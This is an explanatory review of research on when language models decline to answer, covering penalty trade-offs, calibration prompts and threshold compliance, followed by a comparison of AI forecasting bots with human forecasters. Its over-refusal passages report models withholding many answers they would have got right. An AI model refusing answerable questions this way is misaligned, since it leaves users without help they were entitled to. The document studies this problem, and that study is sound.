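Declining more often is worthwhile when k times the number of errors avoided is greater than the number of right answers lost. The table applies this test to two methods, using numbers per 100 questions calculated from the published scores. The first is a consistency check, which Kalai and colleagues tested with frontier models on SimpleQA without stating a penalty. The model answers twice, compares its answers and declines if they disagree. The second is reinforced hesitation, applied to Qwen3.5-4B on difficult maths problems.

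| Change | Errors avoided | Right answers lost | Worth it if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check, Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Consistency check, GPT-5 | 30 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Consistency check, Grok 4 | 32 | 13 | 0.4 |
| Consistency check, Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Reinforced hesitation, penalty raised from 0 to 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Reinforced hesitation, penalty raised from 1 to 10 | 3.5 | 25 | 7 |

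Making a model slightly more cautious prevents errors while losing few right answers. As caution increases, the model loses many more right answers for each error it avoids, because it has already declined the questions it was most likely to get wrong. With a penalty of 10, the maths model got only 2.75% of the problems wrong, but it declined about a third of them. Losing 25 right answers to avoid 3.5 errors is still sensible if each error really does as much harm as ten right answers do good.

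A benchmark with only unanswerable questions can't show this trade-off, since a model could get full marks by declining everything. Such questions can still reveal a tendency to guess. Mohamadi and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, which uses unanswerable questions, as part of the evidence that training a model to reason can make it less willing to decline. A model with high accuracy can still guess when it doesn't know. According to the blog Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on the AA-Omniscience knowledge test in April 2026, but its hallucination rate was almost 90%.

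### Prompts, payoffs and over-refusal

A prompt can also change how often a model declines, without any training. The prompt in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines an instruction to state confidence, the points for each outcome, and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main experiment, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and declining earned 0.4. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) points on average, which is more than 0.4 only when p is above 70%.

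When a model declined, the researchers asked again and required a guess. This showed which refusals had prevented an error and which had withheld a right answer. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, calculated per 100 questions from the published rates.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined, would have been wrong | Declined, would have been right |
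|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 23 | 6 | 45 | 26 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 35 | 9 |
| Keeping the answers with the highest stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 35 | 8 |

The third method kept as many answers as I-CALM, and for this model it chose them slightly better. I-CALM did better on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B. To measure how well refusals were targeted, Zong and colleagues subtracted the share of right answers withheld from the share of errors withheld. Averaged over the three models, I-CALM scored 28.7% higher on this measure than the best alternative that answered as many questions. Of the three instructions, the credit for declining had the strongest effect, and asking for confidence helped prevent excessive refusals.

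GPT-5 mini didn't follow the payoffs. If it had answered only when it had more than a 70% chance of being right, more than 70% of its answers should have been correct, but about 65% were. It earned about 34 points per 100 questions under the announced payoffs, while declining every question would have earned 40.

The opposite problem is over-refusal, in which a model declines questions it has a good enough chance of getting right. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions, too few to be useful. Zong and colleagues also describe GPT-5 mini's response to that prompt as excessive, since it withheld more than half of its right answers. But whether it is excessive depends on the penalty for an error. If a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3 and declining earns nothing, the simple prompt scores 23 − 3 × 6 = 5 points per 100 questions,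 while I-CALM scores −24. The two prompts score about the same when an error loses 1 point.

### Whether declining follows the stated threshold

A model that declines often may be responding to the mention of declining and not to the stated penalty for errors. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 frontier models questions in school maths, medicine and science, announced penalties of up to 100 points per error, and found that the models mostly did not respond to the penalties. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time, with error rates above 10%. At a penalty of 100 points, a model that is right 90% of the time and never declines loses an average of 9.1 points per question.

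*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the difference directly. The main experiment used four small open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B), each saved at three stages of post-training, and 1,000 short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Following the scoring rule from the *Nature* paper, Moon told the models to abstain below a certain probability and gave them partial credit for doing so.

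On half of the questions, Moon also varied whether the prompt included an extra line, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of questions each model declined. The Qwen and Mistral results come from a supplementary test of eight other models.

| Model | Rule only: 50% | 75% | 90% | Rule and extra line: 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
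| OLMo 2 7B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12 | 10 | 8 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
| Average of the 12 versions | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 32 | 29 | 50 | 49 | 50 |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised the average from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it, although it should also have made the models decline more.

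When the line was present, the 12 versions already declined 93% of questions at the lowest threshold, so they had little room to decline more. This can't explain the results without the line, or those of the Qwen and Mistral models, which had plenty of room. Without the line, the models also sometimes declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, which no fixed estimate of their chance of being right could justify. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for one version.

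The wording of the rule affected how often the models declined more than the threshold did. At the same 75% threshold, they declined 24% of questions when Moon expressed the rule as penalty points, and 35% and 10% with two other paraphrases. They declined 55% when they were just permitted to say "I don't know", with no threshold.

The models might have ignored the threshold because they couldn't estimate their chance of being right. Moon checked this on 50 questions by showing a model its own answer, telling it the probability that the answer was correct, and asking whether to give that answer. If the probability is 80%, the model should answer at a threshold of 50% and decline at a threshold of 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46, but the stated threshold still barely affected how often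 it declined ordinary questions.

Applying the threshold outside the model worked better, but the improvement was limited. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, adjusted the probability of "True" using questions with known answers, and kept only answers whose adjusted probability was above the threshold. With this method, the models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The method clearly beat the prompt with the extra line at the 50% threshold, but its advantage was uncertain at 75% and small at 90%. When Moon adjusted the probabilities on TriviaQA and tested the method on the more obscure questions of PopQA, it scored worse at 75% than declining every question.

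Moon then trained OLMo 3 7B to follow the rule, using thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at the 30% threshold, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93% of questions at the 75% threshold. The model had learned to decline in response to a particular prompt, and a harmless change in wording could undo the training.

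These results come from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, so they may not hold for the largest ones. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more often as the threshold rose, and so did GPT-4o in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, though none of them followed the rule exactly. The 11 frontier models that ignored penalties may have behaved differently because of the questions they were asked. Models may have had more practice at declining obscure factual questions than exam problems, but nobody has tested this.

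### What a refusal leaves out

A fixed confidence threshold can't suit every user when errors harm some more than others. Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, a right answer is worth 1 point, and declining is worth 0. A user who will check the answer anyway might lose only 0.25 points if it is wrong, so the answer is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5 points on average. A user who will act on it without checking might lose 9 points, which makes the average −3. Declining would deprive the first user of a useful answer, but answering without a warning could harm the second. Marking the answer "60%" lets each user make the right choice about whether to use it.

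Rewarding calibrated confidence amounts to training for all thresholds at once, as *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* shows. Suppose the model states confidence q, and a user with threshold t sees the answer only if q is at least t. Score 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for declining. If users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average score is

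q + (1 − q²)/2 if the answer is right, and (1 − q²)/2 if it is wrong.

Doubling these scores and subtracting 1 gives 2q − q² and −q². These are exactly the RLCR rewards of Damani and colleagues.

A model trained for one known error penalty can still do better at that penalty. On maths problems, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their specialised copies with a single model trained in the style of RLCR, keeping that model's answers only when its confidence was above a threshold. Both did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the specialised copies scored higher when errors were penalised, especially when the penalty was high. A hospital that would always set the same high penalty might therefore prefer a specialised model.

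Some users also ignore warnings. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could give only wrong answers, state 0% confidence in each, and be perfectly calibrated. Hiding those answers is safer for people who would believe them anyway. Software can hide every answer whose probability of being right is below a cut-off, provided the model reports calibrated probabilities. If the model says only "I don't know", neither the software nor the user can determine whether its best guess had a 10% or a 70% chance of being right.

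## Do AI forecasters match the best people by copying their habits?

By late 2026, the best AI systems could forecast short-term events about as accurately as top human forecasters, at least in contests that score one forecast per question. Better models, longer reasoning and wider searches for information probably explain most of their progress. There is little evidence that telling a model to follow the habits of good forecasters helps. Brier scores in this section use the 0 to 1 scale.

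### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for bots, which are programs that use language models to research a question and submit a forecast. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus chooses for their record on its site, answer some of the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

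The points compare the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

If the professionals assigned the true outcome a probability of 70% and the bots assigned it 60%, the bots score −15. An average of −20.03 means the bots typically assigned about 57% when the professionals assigned 70%. At −0.26, the two probabilities are almost the same.

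| Season | Professionals' lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.3 | −2.4 to 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.3 | about −6 to 7 |

The summer interval is calculated from the published p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. But the data are compatible with a real lead of about six points for either side, so they don't show that the teams are equal.

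Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did in the summer. Combining bots' forecasts narrows the gap. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the best bot alone trailed the professionals' team by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. Adding weak bots undoes this benefit, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.1 points. Metaculus ranks bots by total points, so they can also lose places by missing questions. One spring bot averaged more points per question than six of the professionals but answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

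The close result in the spring also depended on the mix of questions. The bots led by 3.5 points on numeric questions, such as the average price of gasoline in April, but trailed by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and 5.0 on multiple-choice ones. The numeric and multiple-choice samples were small, at 27 and 9 questions. The professionals did better on 64% of all questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

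The tournament can't test how well a bot revises a forecast. In the spring, each question stayed open to the bots for an hour and a half, and Metaculus scored only the forecast that stood when the question closed. The professionals had three days and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. Metaculus (2026) wrote in its announcement of the summer tournament that its normal bot tournaments still "do not require updating".

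### Superforecasters on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute was more favourable to AI in its July 2026 report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is the institute's own test. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes how it works. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions, and there is a new round every two weeks. Software generates half of the questions from data series, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will have risen by a certain date. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

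The superforecasters answered ForecastBench questions only once, in July 2024, so they and the current models have no questions in common. The institute therefore adjusts each score for how hard the questions were. For market questions, it subtracts the market's own Brier score. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculates an adjusted score of −0.0173 for the superforecasters, who scored 0.0830 on 57 questions where the market scored 0.1003. The leading AI system, from the company Cassi AI, has a slightly better adjusted score of −0.0220 on later questions.

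Across both kinds of question, the institute found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and Cassi's system (p = 0.41) or the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). As with the Metaculus comparison, this does not prove that there is no difference. The institute warns that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

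Another difficulty is that forecasters see a market price, about ten days old, with each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with these prices, so its good score was little evidence of its own ability. Dominus calculated that copying the price would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, where higher is better. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 did no better. But Cassi's system scored 76.6, and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 75.6. Even copying the newer price from the day the forecasts were due would have scored only 72.3, so copying can't fully explain either result.

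### Why the verdicts differ

Metaculus reports that professionals won, but not by a significant margin, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports probable parity. Neither organisation found a reliable difference, but their tests compare different things.

| | FutureEval | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| People | Ten current professionals who can confer | 39 superforecasters in July 2024 |
| AI | A team of ten bots | One system at a time |
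| Questions | The same for both sides | Different for people and current models |
| Format | Yes-or-no, numeric and multiple-choice | Yes-or-no |
| Market price | Only if a bot or person looks it up | Supplied with market questions |

ForecastBench's data questions may also favour AI. Forecasters do better on them by looking up many figures and working out how often each one rises or falls, which a program can do faster than a person. AI systems matched superforecasters on these questions in May 2026, before any system ranked above them on market questions.

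Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their usual method. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Good Judgment Project's experiment with teams supports its point about discussion. FutureEval partly meets the objection by letting its professionals confer. They may also use language models in their research, so some of their accuracy in 2026 could come from AI.

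People and bots compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with Preseen, reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in August, when the summer contest was still unfinished. The Cup has only about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so luck has a large effect on who finishes near the top.

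### Prompts modelled on good forecasters

If AI forecasters succeed by copying human habits, telling a model to adopt those habits should improve its forecasts. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers of the Good Judgment Project, tested this in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025). They gave 100 ForecastBench questions to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A plain prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 others added an instruction or changed the wording. The table shows how some of these changes affected the Brier score. Negative numbers are improvements.

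| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Reason in terms of frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Consider pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Critique your own forecast | −0.004 |
| Act as a superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Avoid a bias towards round numbers | +0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

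Only two of the 37 prompts had an effect distinguishable from chance, and both made forecasts worse. One was the Bayesian prompt, and the other had the model propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one. No prompt reliably helped in a second experiment, which combined instructions and added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini.

The Bayesian prompt seems to have made the models' forecasts more extreme without making them more informative. The forecasts were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 under the plain prompt, and their variance rose from 0.185² = 0.034 to 0.250² = 0.063. If the extra variation were unrelated to the outcomes, it would worsen the Brier score by 0.028, almost exactly what Schoenegger and colleagues measured. Step-by-step reasoning also made the forecasts more extreme, but the score improved slightly, so some of that extra variation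 probably reflected real differences between the questions.

The base-rate results are more encouraging than their lack of statistical significance suggests. The Good Judgment Project's probability lesson, which taught people to use base rates, improved the scores of people working alone by about 0.01 to 0.02 on this scale. The estimated benefits of the two base-rate prompts are in the same range, and an experiment with 100 questions and 37 prompts could easily miss a real effect of that size. The results for the superforecaster persona are less encouraging, since its true benefit is unlikely to exceed about 0.01.

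These models are from 2024 and had no access to news, so the experiment could not test whether an instruction would improve their research. Metaculus' own bots provide some evidence on newer models. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same prompt, which already included several good habits: considering the status quo, describing one scenario for each outcome, and remembering that the world usually changes slowly. It ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and with the prompt unchanged, the higher setting did better every time. GPT-5.1's average score relative to the other Metaculus bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points.

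The best of these bots finished 18th of 173, whereas in earlier seasons a simple bot with a good model usually reached the top ten. The software that other competitors build around a model apparently matters more now.

### What the bot makers reported

Metaculus asked the people who built the spring bots how they worked and compared 33 features with the bots' scores. The correlations cover about 42 bots.

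| Feature | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Used GPT-5.4 for the final forecast | 0.42 |
| Checked similar questions or markets | 0.34 |
| Read web pages directly (web scraping) | 0.33 |
| Hours spent on development | 0.32 |
| Calculated base rates explicitly | 0.02 |
| Had a model critique the forecast | −0.07 |
| Considered future scenarios | −0.10 |
| Averaged or otherwise combined several forecasts | −0.19 |
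| Pushed forecasts away from 50% | −0.30 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant after allowing for the number of features. The features at the top concern the model and its research, while those that resemble the habits of good forecasters have correlations near zero. But the survey could easily have missed useful habits. With so few bots and 33 features, a single correlation would have had to reach almost 0.5 to be significant. Even probability training, which helped people, had a much weaker correlation with accuracy in the human tournament.

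The survey also relies on people's descriptions of their own bots. Winners are overrepresented because they had to answer it to receive their prizes. Bots built on the same idea may also differ in how well they carry it out. Results have changed between seasons, too. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review of its own and other research, reports that in the autumn 2025 survey, using explicit base rates had a correlation of 0.38 with score among prize winners. The review recommended using them, but the spring survey provides no further support.

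### Search, a supervisor and a correction for hedging

The investment firm Bridgewater built the AIA Forecaster. Its parts are easier to judge because its developers tested some of them separately. The system produces a forecast in three steps.

1. Several agents search for news and make their own forecasts. Each can use what it has found to decide what to search for next.
2. A supervisor model examines the forecasts and reconciles them.
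3. A formula called Platt scaling corrects the result for hedging, the tendency to stay too close to 50%.

Platt scaling works on the logarithm of the odds:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

If a is 1.5 and b is 0, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4) becomes 89% (odds of 8), 20% becomes 11%, and 50% stays the same. Developers choose a and b using questions with known outcomes. The forecasts keep their order if a is positive, so the adjustment can improve only their calibration.

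Whether a correction should move forecasts toward or away from 50% depends on the system. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of earlier Metaculus bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. But the spring bots that pushed their forecasts away from 50% tended to do worse. The forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied was already overconfident above 50%, so it would need a value of a below 1.

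Search was the most important part of the AIA Forecaster. Removing it made the Brier score on live questions 3.6 times worse. Letting agents choose their searches as they went worked better than a fixed search, and several agents with a supervisor did better than a single agent. The group of agents and their supervisor resembles a team of human forecasters who research a question separately and then discuss it. The tests show that this arrangement helps, but not that the supervisor weighs opposing evidence fairly. Some of the benefit could come from reducing random variation between forecasts.

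On two rounds of ForecastBench, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111 (lower is better). The outcomes were already known when Bridgewater ran this test, and its researchers estimated that 1.65% of search results leaked information from after the forecast date. If each question required 20 results and leaks occurred independently, 28% of questions would have at least one leak. A few useful leaks could explain the system's 0.003 lead.

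*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that even without a search, the choice of questions can leak the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2026 tests a model on settled questions, including whether an event will happen by 2030. The answer to that one must be yes, because a no could not be settled until 2030. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. The Metaculus review cites an experiment in which models told to pretend not to know the outcomes had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that did not know them.

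Live questions avoid these problems. Bridgewater also tested its system on 64 open markets in August 2025. The system scored 0.100, but Bridgewater's researchers said 64 questions were too few to distinguish its performance from the market consensus.

Comparisons can also score the two sides unfairly. The review describes an earlier system that scored 0.0999 on 177 Metaculus questions, slightly worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. After Platt scaling, it scored 0.0934 and appeared to beat the crowd, but nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts. *Pitfalls* adds that a forecaster can top a leaderboard by gambling when many questions depend on the same event, such as an election. Metaculus reduces this risk by giving some related questions in the bot tournament less weight.

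### Equal accuracy without the same habits

A bot can match a superforecaster's accuracy without being good at updating, because the main contests, FutureEval and ForecastBench, score a single forecast and ignore later revisions. Frequent updaters in the Good Judgment Project gained their advantage from such revisions.

Good Judgment argues that AI would do worse there. It says that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, financial markets swung towards expecting the US Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. It also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market at forecasting the Federal Reserve's decisions and relied heavily on market prices. Such a system would repeat the market's overreactions. But Good Judgment chose these examples itself, and no AI system was forecasting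 alongside the superforecasters in 2023. Metaculus' Market Pulse tournaments could provide better evidence, because they require bots to keep updating their forecasts while questions are open.

The evidence on other habits is no more direct. None of these contests measures whether a bot looks for evidence against its own view, or whether rounding its forecasts makes them less accurate, as it did for superforecasters. A bot could rank highly by weighing evidence well or by reading far more to make up for weaker judgement, and the leaderboard wouldn't show which.

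de Neufville, an experienced forecaster who doubted in 2025 that AI could compete with the best people, now thinks that the second explanation is largely right. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, he argues, whereas an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Preseen's bot, for instance, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and checked Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans for another. It can also work out historical base rates for almost every part of a forecast. This would be an old habit of good forecasters carried out on a scale that people can't manage, but de Neufville offers examples and not a controlled comparison.

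High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has the habits of good human forecasters. A better test would measure a habit directly, then change it while keeping the model, articles and amount of computation the same. Bridgewater's tests with and without search are a start, and the same approach could show whether a bot benefits from seeking out opposing evidence or revisiting its forecast every day.
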